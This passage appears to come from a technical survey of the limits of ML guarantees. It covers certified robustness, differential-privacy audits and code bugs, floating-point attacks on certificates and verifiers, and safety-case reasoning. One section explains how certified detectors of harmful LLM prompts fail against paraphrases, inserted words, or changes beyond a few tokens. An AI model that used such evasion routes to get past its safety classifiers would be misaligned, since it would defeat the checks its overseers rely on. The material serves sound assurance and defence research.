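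Each of these theorems covers one kind of change, but a photograph of a sticker on a bent road sign at dusk combines changes in angle, light and distance. A proof about all of them would need a mathematical model of the sign, the light and the camera. Gilmer and colleagues also describe an attacker who knocks the sign over, and no theorem about the image would help against that attack.

### When the right answer changes

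A larger radius can also make a classifier less safe. In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (2020), Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues made small changes to images that led people to label them differently. Some networks provably kept their original label under changes of that size, so their certificates were valid but guaranteed a mistake. Training networks to resist small changes made this error more common.

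If an attacker can change each pixel value by up to 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, they can turn any image into the same uniform grey. Two images can then both have certificates only if the classifier gives them the same answer, even if one is a 3 and the other an 8. Researchers often use a limit of 0.3 for handwritten digits, which isn't far below 0.5.

A smaller parameter is better in this case. An engineer could look for a suitable value by showing people images from the edge of the certified region and asking what they see. A theorem that excluded these cases automatically would need a formal definition of what a picture means, and Mangal and colleagues doubt anyone can supply one.

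### Certificates for language models

Researchers have begun to certify parts of language-model systems in a similar way. *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) certifies safety detectors, which read a prompt and judge whether the request is harmful. The distance is the number of tokens replaced in the prompt. For a detector built on GPT-4o, the average certified radius was 2.02 tokens over 50 harmful requests, most of them short.

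The detector scores many copies of the prompt, and a program randomly replaces each token in each copy with probability β. A variant that masks tokens instead has a simpler formula. If the average score is p_A for the original prompt, then after someone changes d tokens it is at least

p_A − (1 − β^d)

The program masks all d changed tokens in a fraction β^d of the copies, where the change therefore makes no difference. With β at 0.1 and two changed tokens, that fraction is 1%. So even if the detector gives every copy of the original prompt the highest score of 1, the certificate guarantees an average score of only 0.01 for the altered prompt.

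Chen and colleagues can certify two changes only because their detector raises the alarm at an average score of 0.000046, or about 1 in 22,000. Raising this threshold to 0.1 cut the average radius to zero in six of their test configurations. For masking, this follows from the formula, which gives a guaranteed score of p_A − 0.9 after one changed token. No finite number of samples can establish that p_A is exactly 1, so the guaranteed score is always just below the 0.1 threshold.

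A detector with such a low threshold is usable only if harmless prompts hardly ever reach that threshold. Chen and colleagues set the threshold using harmless prompts from a benchmark, but they didn't independently estimate how many false alarms it would cause in wider use.

The radius also depends on the number of copies. Chen and colleagues used a million per prompt. With 10,000, the average radius in the same six configurations would fall from 1.64 to 1.39 for masking and from 1.63 to 1.37 for random replacement. Each certificate holds with 99% confidence.

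Chen and colleagues report a larger radius, 6.41, for a detector built on Llama-3-8B in what they call the suffix setting. The first ten tokens of the prompt stay fixed. The program adds 20 copies of a padding string to the end of the prompt and applies noise, with β at 0.25, to everything after the fixed tokens. The radius measures replacements within this noised region, and they caution that it doesn't certify a suffix of any particular length.

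This radius increases with noise, averaging 11.47 at a β of 0.5 and becoming infinite at a β of 1. At that point none of the original text remains in the noisy region, so the detector can't react to any change there. A classifier that ignores its input would also have an infinite radius, so the infinite radius here is not reassuring.

Neither figure covers a paraphrased request, since nearly every token may differ. Inserting a word is also a problem because it shifts all the later tokens. Both figures concern the detector, not the language model's output. Chen and colleagues describe a way to certify the output in principle, but expect it to be difficult in practice.

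For short prompts, a larger radius would achieve little. Chen and colleagues estimated that someone could change an average of 2.12 tokens before a request might stop being harmful, and the GPT-4o detector's radius is already close to that. Chen and colleagues suggest that future methods may need a measure of distance based on meaning, which would require a different theorem.

When Chen and colleagues lengthened the prompts by repeating each request five times, their estimate rose to 14.6 tokens, but the certificate for the Llama-3-8B detector reached only about 6.6. Most of the shortfall came from the noise, which affects important and unimportant words equally often.

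### How much of the operating conditions a proof covers

A verified region can be a tiny part of the conditions in which people will use a system. For example, the ACAS Xu property about a head-on intruder covers about one part in 40 million of the networks' input space. A region that spans half the range of each of five inputs covers only 1/32 of the input space, and each additional input halves that share.

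EASA asks developers to show that they have covered the operating conditions completely, but doesn't say how. *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems* (Stefani, Christensen and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to measure this coverage (ODD stands for operational design domain, the aviation term for operating conditions). The method divides the range of each input into intervals, which splits the input space into boxes, and counts the boxes that contain at least one test case.

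Stefani and colleagues use the example of VerticalCAS, a collision-avoidance system that tells pilots to climb or descend. Its five inputs are the difference in height, the vertical speeds of the two aircraft, the time until they are closest, and the previous advice. Dividing up the range of these inputs gives 55,296,000 boxes. They reduced this to 192,000 by ignoring the previous advice and assuming that the other aircraft flies level.

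They also removed situations that couldn't lead to a collision. The aircraft can climb or descend at no more than 3,200 feet per minute, or about 53 feet per second, and a near miss means passing within 100 feet vertically. If t seconds remain, only height differences of up to

100 + 53t feet

can still matter, up to the limit of 1,500 feet that the study considers. After leaving out aircraft that were already moving apart, they had 76,416 boxes. Existing test data with 1.97 million entries reached 2,001 of them, or 2.62%. The data came from earlier projects that hadn't aimed for full coverage, but the result shows how little the number of test cases can reveal about coverage.

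The method also lists untested boxes, which engineers can turn into new tests. But covering all 76,416 boxes would still leave out every encounter in which the other aircraft climbs or descends. If the other aircraft could climb or descend as fast as the first, the two could close a 1,500-foot gap in about 13 seconds instead of 26, and more situations would count as dangerous. Leaving out aircraft that are moving apart is also risky, because bad advice could send one back towards the other.

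Someone also has to choose the size of the boxes. Stefani and colleagues made them 30 feet high, slightly less than the height of an Airbus A320. If the boxes were large enough, a handful of tests would cover them all. Halving the intervals for all three remaining inputs would give eight times as many boxes, and the same data would probably cover a smaller share of them.

Stefani and colleagues stress that a covered box shows only that someone tested one point in it, and the system may have given the wrong advice at that point. A proof can establish a property for every point in a box. For a system with so few inputs, engineers could prove the property box by box, closing much of the gap by enlarging the verified region. Factors missing from the inputs, such as how quickly a pilot responds, would still require a theorem about a larger model.

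Counting boxes also gives a situation that arises on every flight the same weight as one that almost never happens. To estimate a failure rate, a manufacturer needs the operational profile, the probability of each kind of input in use. Adding the probabilities of the proved boxes would give the chance that an input falls inside the verified region.

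## What attacks and implementation errors show about the stated bounds

Even a theorem about the right risk guarantees nothing about software that doesn't do what the proof assumes. For differential privacy, the usual check is a privacy audit, in which testers attack a training program and measure how much it leaks. A successful attack gives a lower limit on the privacy loss, and if that limit exceeds the stated ε, which is the proof's upper limit, the proof or the code is wrong.

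Audits have found programs that leaked far more than their developers claimed. Testers have also attacked correct programs and found much less leakage than the theorem allows, but that result is harder to interpret.

### From an attack to a lower bound

The testers choose one record, known as a canary, and train many models with it and many without it. For each model, an attacker guesses whether the canary was in the training data. The true-positive rate (TPR) is the share of models trained with the canary that the attacker correctly flags, and the false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of the others that the attacker wrongly flags. Rearranging the earlier limit on the TPR, e^ε · FPR + δ, gives

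ε ≥ ln[ (TPR − δ) / FPR ]

In *Adversary Instantiation* (2021), Nasr, Song and colleagues tested private training on CIFAR-10 with a stated ε of 4 and an ordinary image as the canary. Their attacker had a TPR of 1.7% and an FPR of 0.2%, and these measured rates give a lower bound on ε of 2.1. But the FPR comes from only two false alarms in 1,000 trials, so the true rate could easily be higher. At 95% confidence, the TPR could be as low as 0.99% and the FPR as high as 0.72%, which reduces the lower bound to 0.31.

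The number of trials also limits what an audit can find. Even if the attacker guesses correctly in all 1,000 trials, the lower bound on ε is only 5.60, so the audit could not contradict a hospital's stated ε of 21, however badly the hospital's code was broken. By the same calculation, contradicting that figure would take about five billion trials.

### How close the best attacks come

*Adversary Instantiation* gave its attackers more power in stages. The strongest attacker chose the whole training set, inserted its own changes into the model's updates and observed every training step. It also set the learning rate to zero so that ordinary learning could not obscure the inserted changes. The theorem covers this setup, although nobody would train a useful model this way, and the measured leakage came close to the theorem's limit.

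Nasr, Hayes and colleagues (2023), in *Tight Auditing of Differentially Private Machine Learning*, got almost as close with ordinary training data. At each step, they compared updates with and without a planted change. After rescaling, the measurements follow a bell curve centred on 1 with the change and on 0 without it. They assumed that the leakage had the shape the noise should produce, so they could use measurements from every training step and needed only two training runs.

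Steinke, Nasr and Jagielski (2023), in *Privacy Auditing with One (1) Training Run*, reduced the number of training runs needed for an audit to one. The testers prepare many canaries and flip a coin to decide whether to include each one. After training, they guess which canaries were included, skipping any they are unsure about. When δ is zero, each guess has at most an e^ε/(1 + e^ε) chance of being right. If 90 out of 100 guesses are right, the testers can be 95% confident that ε is at least 1.6.

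One-run audits make it practical to test large models, but the lower bound they give on privacy loss depends heavily on the attack. *Enhancing One-run Privacy Auditing with Quantile Regression-Based Membership Inference* (2025) reports that a better method of guessing which examples were in the training data raised that bound by up to three times.

Most attackers can't watch the training or alter its updates. In *Revisiting the Provable-Auditable Privacy Gap of DP-SGD*, Modi, Balaji and colleagues (2026) planted unusual or mislabelled images in two standard datasets and then examined only the finished models. The table shows how much the measured leakage depends on the attacker's access.

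| What the attacker chooses | What the attacker sees | Stated ε | Measured lower bound | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One ordinary image | Final model | 4 | 0.31 | *Adversary Instantiation* |
| All the data and some updates | Every step | 4 | 3.6 | *Adversary Instantiation* |
| Some updates | Every step | 8 | About 7 | Nasr and colleagues |
| One planted image | Final model | 8 | 1.6 at best | Nasr and colleagues |
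| One planted image | Final model | 10 | 0.47 to 3.46 | Modi and colleagues |

A hospital that releases only a finished model may therefore leak much less than its ε allows. If several hospitals train a model together and exchange updates at every step, each has nearly the access that the theorem assumes an attacker has, so they should treat the stated ε as a realistic estimate of what a dishonest partner could learn.

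The measured figures can also be too high. Testers often try many attack thresholds and report the best one, choosing it and measuring its success on the same models. They may also assume that the leakage follows a bell curve where the theory doesn't guarantee it. Modi and colleagues used both shortcuts for their main results to allow comparison with earlier work. When they measured success on separate models, the lower bounds for ordinary private training often shrank by a factor of three to ten.

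### Why a failed attack doesn't replace the proof

The most encouraging evidence for large privacy budgets comes from medical imaging. In 2024 Alexander Ziller and colleagues trained networks on images including skin lesions and liver scans, then tried to reconstruct the images from the training process. Training with differential privacy stopped the reconstructions they tried, with almost no loss of accuracy, even at an ε far too large to rule anything out in theory. They concluded that it is negligent to train on sensitive data without any differential privacy.

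That is a good argument for adding a little noise rather than none. It doesn't show that the models were safe to release, since an attacker who can't rebuild a patient's scan may still be able to tell that the patient was in the dataset. Hayes and colleagues found that an attacker with a shortlist of candidate images needs much less information than one who starts from nothing.

*Adversary Instantiation* notes that an attack may do poorly because the training leaks less than the theorem allows or because a better attack exists. A defence called HAMP illustrates the second case. It replaces a model's reported confidence scores with uninformative ones, which defeats attacks that rely on those scores. Aerni and colleagues then designed an attack that uses only the predicted labels. When Modi and colleagues repeated it, the attack identified 28.5% of the planted training images while wrongly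 flagging 0.1% of the others.

Modi and colleagues also built their own defence, which repeatedly discards the images in each class that would change the model most during training. They proved that this doesn't increase the stated ε, which stayed at 10. In the six tests behind the table's last row, the measured lower bound fell to zero four times and to at most 0.69 in the other two. Accuracy dropped by about one percentage point or less.

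They accept that their program may be more private than the theorem shows, or that current audits may miss the leak. They also found one attack that the defence made more effective. If an attacker could insert updates directly and knew the filter's settings, the measured ε for a group of 1,100 planted updates rose from 4.43 to 27.26. This doesn't contradict the stated ε of 10, which applies to a single record, and few real attackers have that much access. But a defence that looks nearly perfect against one set of attacks can make a different attack more effective.

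The filter can also remove rare cases entirely, which might not show up in average accuracy. In a test with digits in two colours, where 0.5% of each class had the unusual colour, it discarded every image with that colour. A hospital that used such a filter might protect the privacy of patients with rare conditions but train a model that never learns to diagnose them. Without the filter, these patients may face the greatest privacy risk. In a milder version of the test, where a quarter of the images had the unusual colour, the measured ε was 1.145 for a minority image and 0.043 for a majority image.

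An audit covers only the attacks available when it is run. Cyffers argues that privacy measurements based only on known attacks are unlikely to stay valid as machine learning develops.

### Noise that gives away the answer

The proofs assume continuous noise, but computers store numbers in floating point, which has limited precision. The usual methods for generating noise also skip many of the possible floating-point values.

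Suppose a crude noise generator could produce only multiples of 0.3. If the true count is 100, the published figure might be 100.9 or 101.2. If it is 101, the figure might be 101 or 101.3. Someone who sees 101.2 knows the count was 100 and not 101, although the noise should have left them unsure.

Real gaps are far smaller, but Ilya Mironov showed in 2012 that an attacker can exploit them in the same way. A few queries were enough to attack any of the four general-purpose privacy systems then publicly available. However small an ε the user chose, some outputs were possible with one dataset and impossible with its neighbour, which violates the guarantee for every finite ε when δ is zero.

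Lowering ε doesn't fix this, because the larger noise still comes from the same faulty generator. Developers can round the published result to a coarser scale, or use noise that takes only whole-number values and has its own proof. Researchers have also written noise generators and proved them correct in the proof checker Lean, and Amazon Web Services uses them in its privacy products.

### Mistakes in training code

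In 2022 Florian Tramèr and colleagues audited a published training program with a stated ε of 0.21. They trained 100,000 models and found that the true ε was at least 2.79. An ε of 0.21 means a result can multiply an attacker's odds by at most 1.2, while an ε of 2.79 allows a factor of 16. The code added too little noise because it scaled the noise incorrectly for the batch size.

Nasr and colleagues planted similar errors in a program with a stated ε of 1.27 to see which ones an audit would catch. One error made the program limit the average effect of a batch instead of each example's effect, and the audit measured an ε above 35. Older audit methods also detected a problem, but their results were below 10, so a reader might have concluded that some protection remained.

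In another test, the program added too little noise, raising the true ε to 1.57. The new audit detected the difference, while the older methods missed it even when the true ε was 2.17. So a clean result from a weak audit can rule out only large mistakes.

A third planted error let the random number generator start from only 100 settings, so it could produce only 100 different sets of noise. Two of the older methods missed this error. A similar error has occurred in practice, when an official example for JAX, Google's machine-learning software, reused its random settings.

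An audit that trains thousands of models can take days and doesn't show which line of code is at fault. *Privacy in Theory, Bugs in Practice* (Cebere, Erb and colleagues, 2026) describes a faster test for developers. It runs a program on two datasets that differ in one record and forces every noisy step to give the same output both times. Any remaining difference between the runs must come from the private data. The test also checks whether the inputs to each noisy step differ by more than the program's stated sensitivity.

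They examined 12 open-source libraries and found 13 privacy violations, including these:

- MOSTLY AI's engine for synthetic data could run two private steps on the same column and count only one. It then reported ε but spent 2ε.
- In Synthcity, another synthetic-data library, certain settings reduced the noise to zero, so the program published the true value whatever ε the user had chosen.
- SmartNoise removed extreme values from a copy of the data but then did its calculation with the original. One extreme record could change the result by far more than the noise was meant to cover.
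- Diffprivlib used only the lower end of a feature's range to work out part of its sensitivity. For a feature between 0 and 100, that gives a sensitivity of 0 where the correct figure is 10,000.

Private-PGM also had a violation, which a developer had apparently introduced while moving correct research code into the library. A review of the original paper and its code would have missed it. The proofs behind these methods were mostly correct, and the errors came from the code.

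The test found no errors in several other libraries, including OpenDP's Python tools and JAX Privacy. Cebere and colleagues warn that a clean result applies only to the datasets and parts of the program that were tested. They also stopped at the first error in each program, so the faulty programs may contain more.

### Shuffled data

The accounting for private training usually assumes that the program draws each batch at random. The randomness protects people because an attacker who studies one update doesn't know whose data went into it. If each batch has a 1% chance of including a given record, there is a 37% chance that the record is in none of the first 100 batches.

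Many programs shuffle the dataset and work through it in order, which is faster than sampling each batch at random. If the data is split into 100 equal batches, each record appears in exactly one of them. According to Modi and colleagues, researchers commonly report the ε for random sampling even for shuffled data, although the theorem doesn't apply to it.

In 2024 Meenatchi Sundaram Muthu Selva Annamalai and colleagues audited programs of this kind and found that the true privacy loss could be up to four times the stated ε. If the stated ε is 2 but the true value is 8, an attacker's odds can grow by a factor of up to about 3,000 instead of 7. The gap varied with the settings and the attacker's access, so a hospital can't correct its stated ε by multiplying it by four.

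An audit can easily miss this error. Nasr and colleagues tested whether the noise was right, usually by including their planted change at every step, and they say this approach would probably not catch biased sampling. The hospital should either draw its batches as the theorem assumes or calculate ε without assuming random sampling, which gives a larger but valid figure.

### Certificates that rounding breaks

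Rounding also affects robustness certificates. On most computers, adding 0.1 and 0.2 gives 0.30000000000000004. A classifier does many such calculations for each image, and when two labels have almost equal scores, the rounding errors can change which one it picks.

In 2022 Jiankai Jin, Olga Ohrimenko and Benjamin Rubinstein searched for images just inside a certified radius for which rounding would change the classifier's answer. They succeeded more than half the time for simple linear classifiers with random parameters. They also succeeded against neural networks, though less often, and some of the rounding errors they exploited were as small as 10⁻¹³.

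These images lie so close to the edge of the certified region that a company could protect itself by reporting a slightly smaller radius. Václav Voráček and Matthias Hein published a more serious example in 2023. Randomized smoothing certified a radius of 1.26 around an input, although an input only 0.8 away got a different answer. As in Mironov's attack, the floating-point noise left traces of the original value, and they had designed the classifier to react to those traces. An ordinary classifier is unlikely to do this, but a dishonest supplier could build one that does.

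Exact verifiers have the same weakness. In 2020 Kai Jia and Martin Rinard took a network that a verifier had proved robust around certain images, and found altered images within the proved region that the network misclassified. The verifier modelled the network with idealised arithmetic, but the network used rounded numbers. They also built a network to make another verifier give a false proof. An assessor therefore can't assume that a verifier designed to help honest engineers will be reliable when a developer is trying to get a particular result.

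Verifiers also contain ordinary programming errors. The organisers of the annual verification competition can recognise a false proof only if another tool finds a counterexample. Otherwise, the proof counts as correct. In 2024 another group of researchers trained networks with hidden counterexamples they already knew about, and used those networks to find errors in leading verifiers.

### What an assessor should ask for

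An assessor should start with the code that will run. For differential privacy, Cebere and colleagues recommend using established libraries that track sensitivity automatically, such as OpenDP, and having developers define neighbouring datasets explicitly. If the guarantee covers adding or removing one record, replacing a record counts as two changes, so the privacy loss can reach 2ε. A hospital that mixes the two definitions can miscalculate its total privacy loss even if every component is correct.

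The hospital also needs two audits, because finding errors in the code calls for a more powerful attacker than the released model would realistically face. To test the code, the testers should watch every training step and insert their own updates, which gives them the best chance of measuring a leak above the stated ε. To estimate what the released model reveals, they should have only the access outsiders will have, and choose canaries that resemble the most exposed patients. The second audit can't confirm the stated ε, and a low result doesn't justify lowering it.

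The audit report should include how many models the testers trained, whether they measured success on separate models, and how large a leak they could have detected. A finding of "no violation" is little evidence for a stated ε of 21 if the audit could not have measured an ε above 5.60.

For a verified network, the assessor should ask for a proof that a separate program can check. Anyone can confirm a counterexample by running the network on it, but without such a proof, accepting a verifier's report that no counterexample exists means trusting thousands of lines of code.

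The single neuron from the first section is an example. Its inputs satisfy a ≤ 0.6 and b ≥ 0.1, and a violation would require 2a − b ≥ 1.2. Doubling the first inequality and subtracting the second gives 2a − b ≤ 1.1, so a violation is impossible. The verifier only has to output the multipliers, 2 and 1, and a short program can repeat the arithmetic. A larger network needs a list of multipliers for every pattern of active neurons that the verifier has to rule out, but each list is just as simple to check.

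In 2022 Omri Isac and colleagues added proof production to the Marabou verifier and tested it on the ACAS Xu collision-avoidance networks. Marabou produced proofs in almost all cases and took little extra time. Not every verifier can produce proofs, and an assessor who has to accept one that can't should at least ask for a second, independently written tool to confirm its result.

A checked proof may still describe a network with exact arithmetic, while the aircraft's computer rounds. The engineers therefore need to calculate the largest error that rounding could cause on that computer and prove the property with at least that much margin. For the neuron, the proven bound of 1.1 is 0.1 below the limit of 1.2, and that margin is far larger than any rounding error. If the limit were 1.1, the proof would still hold for exact arithmetic, but rounding could push the computed output over the limit.

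## Combining a guarantee with other evidence in a deployment decision

Audits and proof checkers reduce the chance that a guarantee is wrong, but they never eliminate it. In a deployment decision, the remaining chance of error often matters more than the number in the theorem.

Suppose the premises behind a guarantee are false with probability x. If they are true, the system fails with probability at most p each time someone uses it. If they are false, nobody knows how badly it will do, so a cautious assessor assumes that it always fails. The total probability of failure is then at most

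x + (1 − x)p

If p, the failure probability given by the theorem, is one in a million and x, the probability that its premises are false, is 1%, the total is 1.0001%, and 99.99% of that comes from x. A stronger theorem that lowered p to one in a billion would still leave the total at about 1%, whereas evidence that halved x would reduce it to about 0.5%.

Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues derived this bound in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (2011), after a dispute over the software protection system at Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station. The system was originally supposed to fail at most once in 10,000 demands. Experts couldn't agree that the evidence supported this, and the regulators eventually accepted one in 1,000. Some of the reasoning at the time seemed to be that anyone fairly confident of the stricter figure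 could treat the looser one as certain. By the formula, treating the looser figure as certain requires 99.91% confidence in the stricter one.

Assuming that a system will certainly fail if the main claim about it is wrong may be too pessimistic. *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2024) gives an example in which assessors are 99% confident that a system fails at most once in a billion uses, and sure that it fails at most once in 1,000. The overall probability of failure per use is then at most about one in 100,000, which is still 10,000 times the claimed rate. The paper recommends preparing a series of weaker fallback claims in case the main one is wrong.

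A doubt of 1% is not especially pessimistic. *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight* (Strigini, 2025) notes that the expensive analyses behind such claims often turn out to be wrong, even when everyone acts in good faith. Tests of privacy libraries found 13 violations in 12 libraries, which suggests a much larger doubt for code that nobody has checked.

Safe operation can reduce the doubt quickly. Bishop and colleagues' 2011 paper considers an expert who is 99% confident that a system fails at most once in 2,000 demands, or 0.05% of the time. The upper limit on the chance that the next demand fails starts at 1.05%, then falls to 0.085% after ten demands without a failure and 0.057% after 50. It cannot fall below 0.05% unless the expert also thinks the system may have no faults at all. If the expert sees a 90% chance of no faults, the limit after 50 demands is 0.012%.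 A formal proof is one of the few kinds of evidence that could justify such a belief.

But the calculation assumes that someone notices every failure. If an insurer extracts diagnoses from a hospital's model, the hospital may never find out, so a year without complaints is weak evidence that the model's privacy guarantee holds.

### Adding up the risk over different inputs

A proof often covers some of the inputs a system will receive and leaves out others. Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, combine these cases by dividing the input space into small cells. For each cell i, they estimate the probability wᵢ that the next input falls in it, which comes from the operational profile, and the probability λᵢ that the classifier gets such an input wrong. The overall failure rate is

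λ = w₁λ₁ + w₂λ₂ + … + wₘλₘ

Suppose there are only three parts. A proof rules out failure in the first, and tests support a low failure rate in the second. Nobody has examined the third, so the assessor assumes the system always fails there.

| Part of the input space | Share of inputs | Failure rate at most | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proved | 0.90 | 0 | 0 |
| Tested | 0.09 | 0.001 | 0.00009 |
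| Unexamined | 0.01 | 1 | 0.01 |

The total is about 0.0101, and 99% of it comes from the unexamined part. Showing that the failure rate in the tested part is ten times lower would barely change the total. Testing half of the unexamined inputs to the same standard as the tested part would cut the total to about 0.0051.

The table understates the uncertainty in two of these figures. If there is a 1% chance that the proof is invalid, the proved part could contribute up to 0.009, nearly doubling the total. The unexamined share is also an estimate. If 10 out of 1,000 sampled inputs fell in that part, the engineer could be 95% confident only that the true share is below about 1.7%.

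Whether a failure rate of 1% is acceptable depends on the alternative. Dong and colleagues suggest comparing AI systems with the people who now do the job, and mention a French rule that a new railway system must be at least as safe as comparable existing ones.

The method divides the possible inputs into cells small enough that every input in a cell should have the same correct label. In the simplest example, the inputs are points on a square divided into 62,500 cells. The estimated failure rate was 0.49% when cells were weighted by how common their inputs were, compared with 0.30% when every cell counted equally, because the classifier made most of its errors where inputs were most common.

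Many cells contain no labelled data. Dong and colleagues give each of these the label that the classifier outputs most often there, so a cell where the classifier is consistently wrong would look perfectly reliable. With images there are far too many cells to check, so they compress each image to a few numbers and examine a random sample of cells. The result is a statistical estimate, even if some cells have proofs.

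The method can still show that a robustness technique does more harm than good. Dong and colleagues trained a wheeled robot's traffic-sign recognition network to resist attacks, and its average precision (a standard accuracy score) fell from 0.98 to about 0.81. They warn that a loss this large can outweigh the gain in robustness and make the system less reliable overall.

An operational profile describes ordinary use, but an attacker who knows which 1% of inputs nobody has examined can send only those, which raises the upper bound on the failure rate from about 0.01 to 1.

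### Refusing what the proof doesn't cover

A run-time monitor is a program that checks each input while the system is in use and passes any it can't accept to a fallback such as a human expert. Suppose a monitor catches all the unexamined inputs in the table, and the expert gets one in 100 of them wrong. The unexamined part then contributes 0.0001 instead of 0.01, and the total falls to about 0.0002.

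The monitor would have to be stricter to resist attackers. The rate of 0.001 in the tested part is an average over ordinary inputs, and an attacker could search for the ones that fail. Only the proved part protects against such a search, so the monitor would have to send the other 10% of inputs to the expert. Attackers could still waste the expert's time, but they couldn't exploit the network's mistakes.

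Such a monitor is much harder to write for images than for a few numbers with fixed ranges. Valentin (2022), in *Towards a Framework for Deep Learning Certification in Safety-Critical Applications*, asks whether a monitor should reject a new combination of familiar features. For example, a landing system may have seen wet runways and runways at night, but never a wet runway at night. It might handle the combination well, and rejecting every such case would make the system much less useful.

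Engineers usually can't multiply the failure rates of a system and its backup to find how often both will fail. If each fails once in 1,000 demands, they will probably fail together more than once in a million demands, because an unusually difficult demand may cause both to fail. In *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, Littlewood and Rushby (2012) found an exception for a backup so simple that it may have no faults.

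Let P_A be the probability that the main system fails on a given demand, and P_B the probability that the backup contains any fault. A backup without faults never fails. Any fault in it was there before the demand arrived, so knowing about the fault doesn't make the main system more likely to fail on that demand. The probability that both fail is therefore at most P_A × P_B. Rushby (2009), in *Software Verification and System Assurance*, describes the possibility of perfection (having no faults) as a bridge between formal proofs and reliability estimates.

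The multiplication no longer works if the same mistake affects both systems, for instance because the engineers misunderstood what the two were supposed to do. Littlewood and Rushby set aside a probability C for such shared faults, which gives a limit of

C + (1 − C) · P_A · P_B

If P_A is one in 1,000 and P_B is one in 100, their product is one in 100,000. Adding a one in 10,000 probability of a shared fault raises the total to about 11 in 100,000, so most of the risk comes from the shared fault. A monitor that reads the same sensors as the system it checks is exposed to this kind of fault.

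Monitors can also cause accidents through false alarms. On American Airlines Flight 903 in 1997, a monitor treated any roll faster than 40 degrees per second as a sign of faulty data. The aircraft really was rolling that fast because it had stalled, but the monitor triggered a reset that blanked the pilots' instrument displays while they were trying to recover. Littlewood and Rushby point out that the monitor did what its designers had specified. A proof that it met its specification would therefore have been correct, but it wouldn't have helped the pilots.

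### When two arguments are better than one

A safety case can also support a single claim with two arguments. Littlewood and Wright (2007), in *The Use of Multi-legged Arguments to Increase Confidence in Safety Claims*, modelled a program whose developers want to show that it fails less than once in 1,000 demands. One argument is a proof that the program meets its specification, and the other is a run of 4,602 tests without a failure. The proof is misleading if the specification is wrong, and the tests are misleading if the oracle, which decides whether each output is correct, is wrong.

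In one example, each of two arguments alone leaves a 12% doubt about the claim, and together they leave 4.5%. That is a substantial reduction, although multiplying the two doubts as if they were independent would have given 1.4%.

The benefit depends heavily on whether the specification and the oracle are likely to be wrong together. In another example, the specification has a 20% chance of being wrong. The remaining doubt is 0.02% if the oracle is always right in those cases and 9.8% if it is always wrong.

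When a hospital combines a privacy proof with an audit, both can share the same mistake. Suppose some patients appear in its records under two different numbers. Engineers who treat each number as a patient will calculate the wrong ε, and testers who use the same list will plant each test record under a single number and miss the error. It would be better for the testers to build their own list of patients from the original records.

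Good results can reduce confidence. Littlewood and Wright searched for unusual combinations of beliefs and found a case in which 17,921 tests without a failure lowered confidence in the claim from 99.6% to 66.8%. A run that long might mean that the program is excellent or that the oracle can't detect failures. An assessor should be similarly suspicious of a privacy audit that measures no leakage when the attacker can see and alter every training step, since the best attacks of that kind usually come close to the theorem's limit.

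### Looking for reasons to doubt

The doubt x in the first formula is hard to estimate, and a team that wants to deploy its system has an incentive to underestimate it. Assurance 2.0, Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby's method for writing safety cases, requires the team to look for defeaters, which are reasons for doubt that would undermine a claim unless someone answers them.

Under *Assurance 2.0* (2020), the team first argues for the claim in ordinary language, with reasoning strict enough that the claim follows if the evidence is sound. The team then searches for defeaters, which are reasons to doubt the argument, and may build a whole counter-case arguing that the system is unsafe. *Automating Semantic Analysis of System Assurance Cases using Goal-directed ASP* (2024) describes this search as a way to reduce confirmation bias. Before the case is complete, someone must explicitly accept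 any doubts the team can't resolve.

*Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) distinguishes rebutting defeaters, which suggest a claim is false, from undercutting defeaters, which only weaken the support for it. If a hospital claims an ε of 0.8 and an audit finds that ε is at least 2, the audit rebuts the claim. If the audit instead supported the claim, but the hospital later discovers that its testers audited an old version of the program, the discovery undercuts that support, though ε may still be 0.8.

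Some engineers measure progress by counting the defeaters they have resolved, so 9|10 means nine out of ten. But, as *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024) explains, nobody has defined how much confidence each resolved defeater should add. A team could reach 9|10 by resolving nine trivial defeaters and leaving open whether the program adds any noise. The count helps track the work, but a deployment decision should depend on what the unresolved defeater is.

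### Guarantees that hold on average

Two papers from 2026 propose guarantees that are weaker than worst-case ones but easier to obtain. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski, 2026) tries to avoid the heavy computation of randomized smoothing, which ran the network 2,000 times for each image in the paper's tests. The paper replaces smoothing's certificate with a quick check and uses a sample of ordinary images to set how strict that check must be.

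The guarantee is marginal, meaning it holds on average over the images the system will receive. If the engineer sets a limit of, for example, 5%, then on average at most 5% of all images received will be ones that the check approves even though an attacker has changed their labels. With a radius of 0.14 on ImageNet, the method certified 56% of images using a total of 51 runs per image, while randomized smoothing certified 70% using 2,000.

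The attacker may make any change within the radius, but the guarantee assumes that the original image is drawn at random from the same source as the sample. The 5% limit therefore doesn't apply if the attacker can choose which image to alter. Zargarbashi and colleagues also note that the guarantee doesn't hold separately for each class or group. If 100 out of 10,000 images show a rare disease, a 5% limit allows 500 wrong approvals, which could include all 100 images of the disease.

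Levy and Perl (2026), in *Bounding the Black Box*, want regulators to use statistical certificates. A regulator would first set an acceptable failure probability and the range of inputs over which it applies. Testers would then estimate the system's failure rate without access to its internal workings. The regulator would thus be responsible for a choice that engineers often make now, and the test would have a clear pass mark.

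The testers estimate the failure rate around one input by making small random changes to it many times and recording the highest score any wrong label receives each time. They fit a bell curve to these scores, transforming them first if necessary, and use it to calculate how often a wrong label would score too high. The curve lets them estimate the rate of failures too rare to appear in the sample, but the estimate can be badly wrong if the true distribution has a different shape. Levy and Perl acknowledge that the bell-curve assumption doesn't always hold, for instance when the changes are random typing errors in a language model's input.

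The testers then average the results over many inputs and use Hoeffding's inequality to allow for sampling error. For a margin of 0.001 at 95% confidence, this takes about 1.5 million inputs. The method may be practical for a modest safety target, but not for aviation's limit of one failure in a billion hours for critical functions. It also deliberately excludes attacks.

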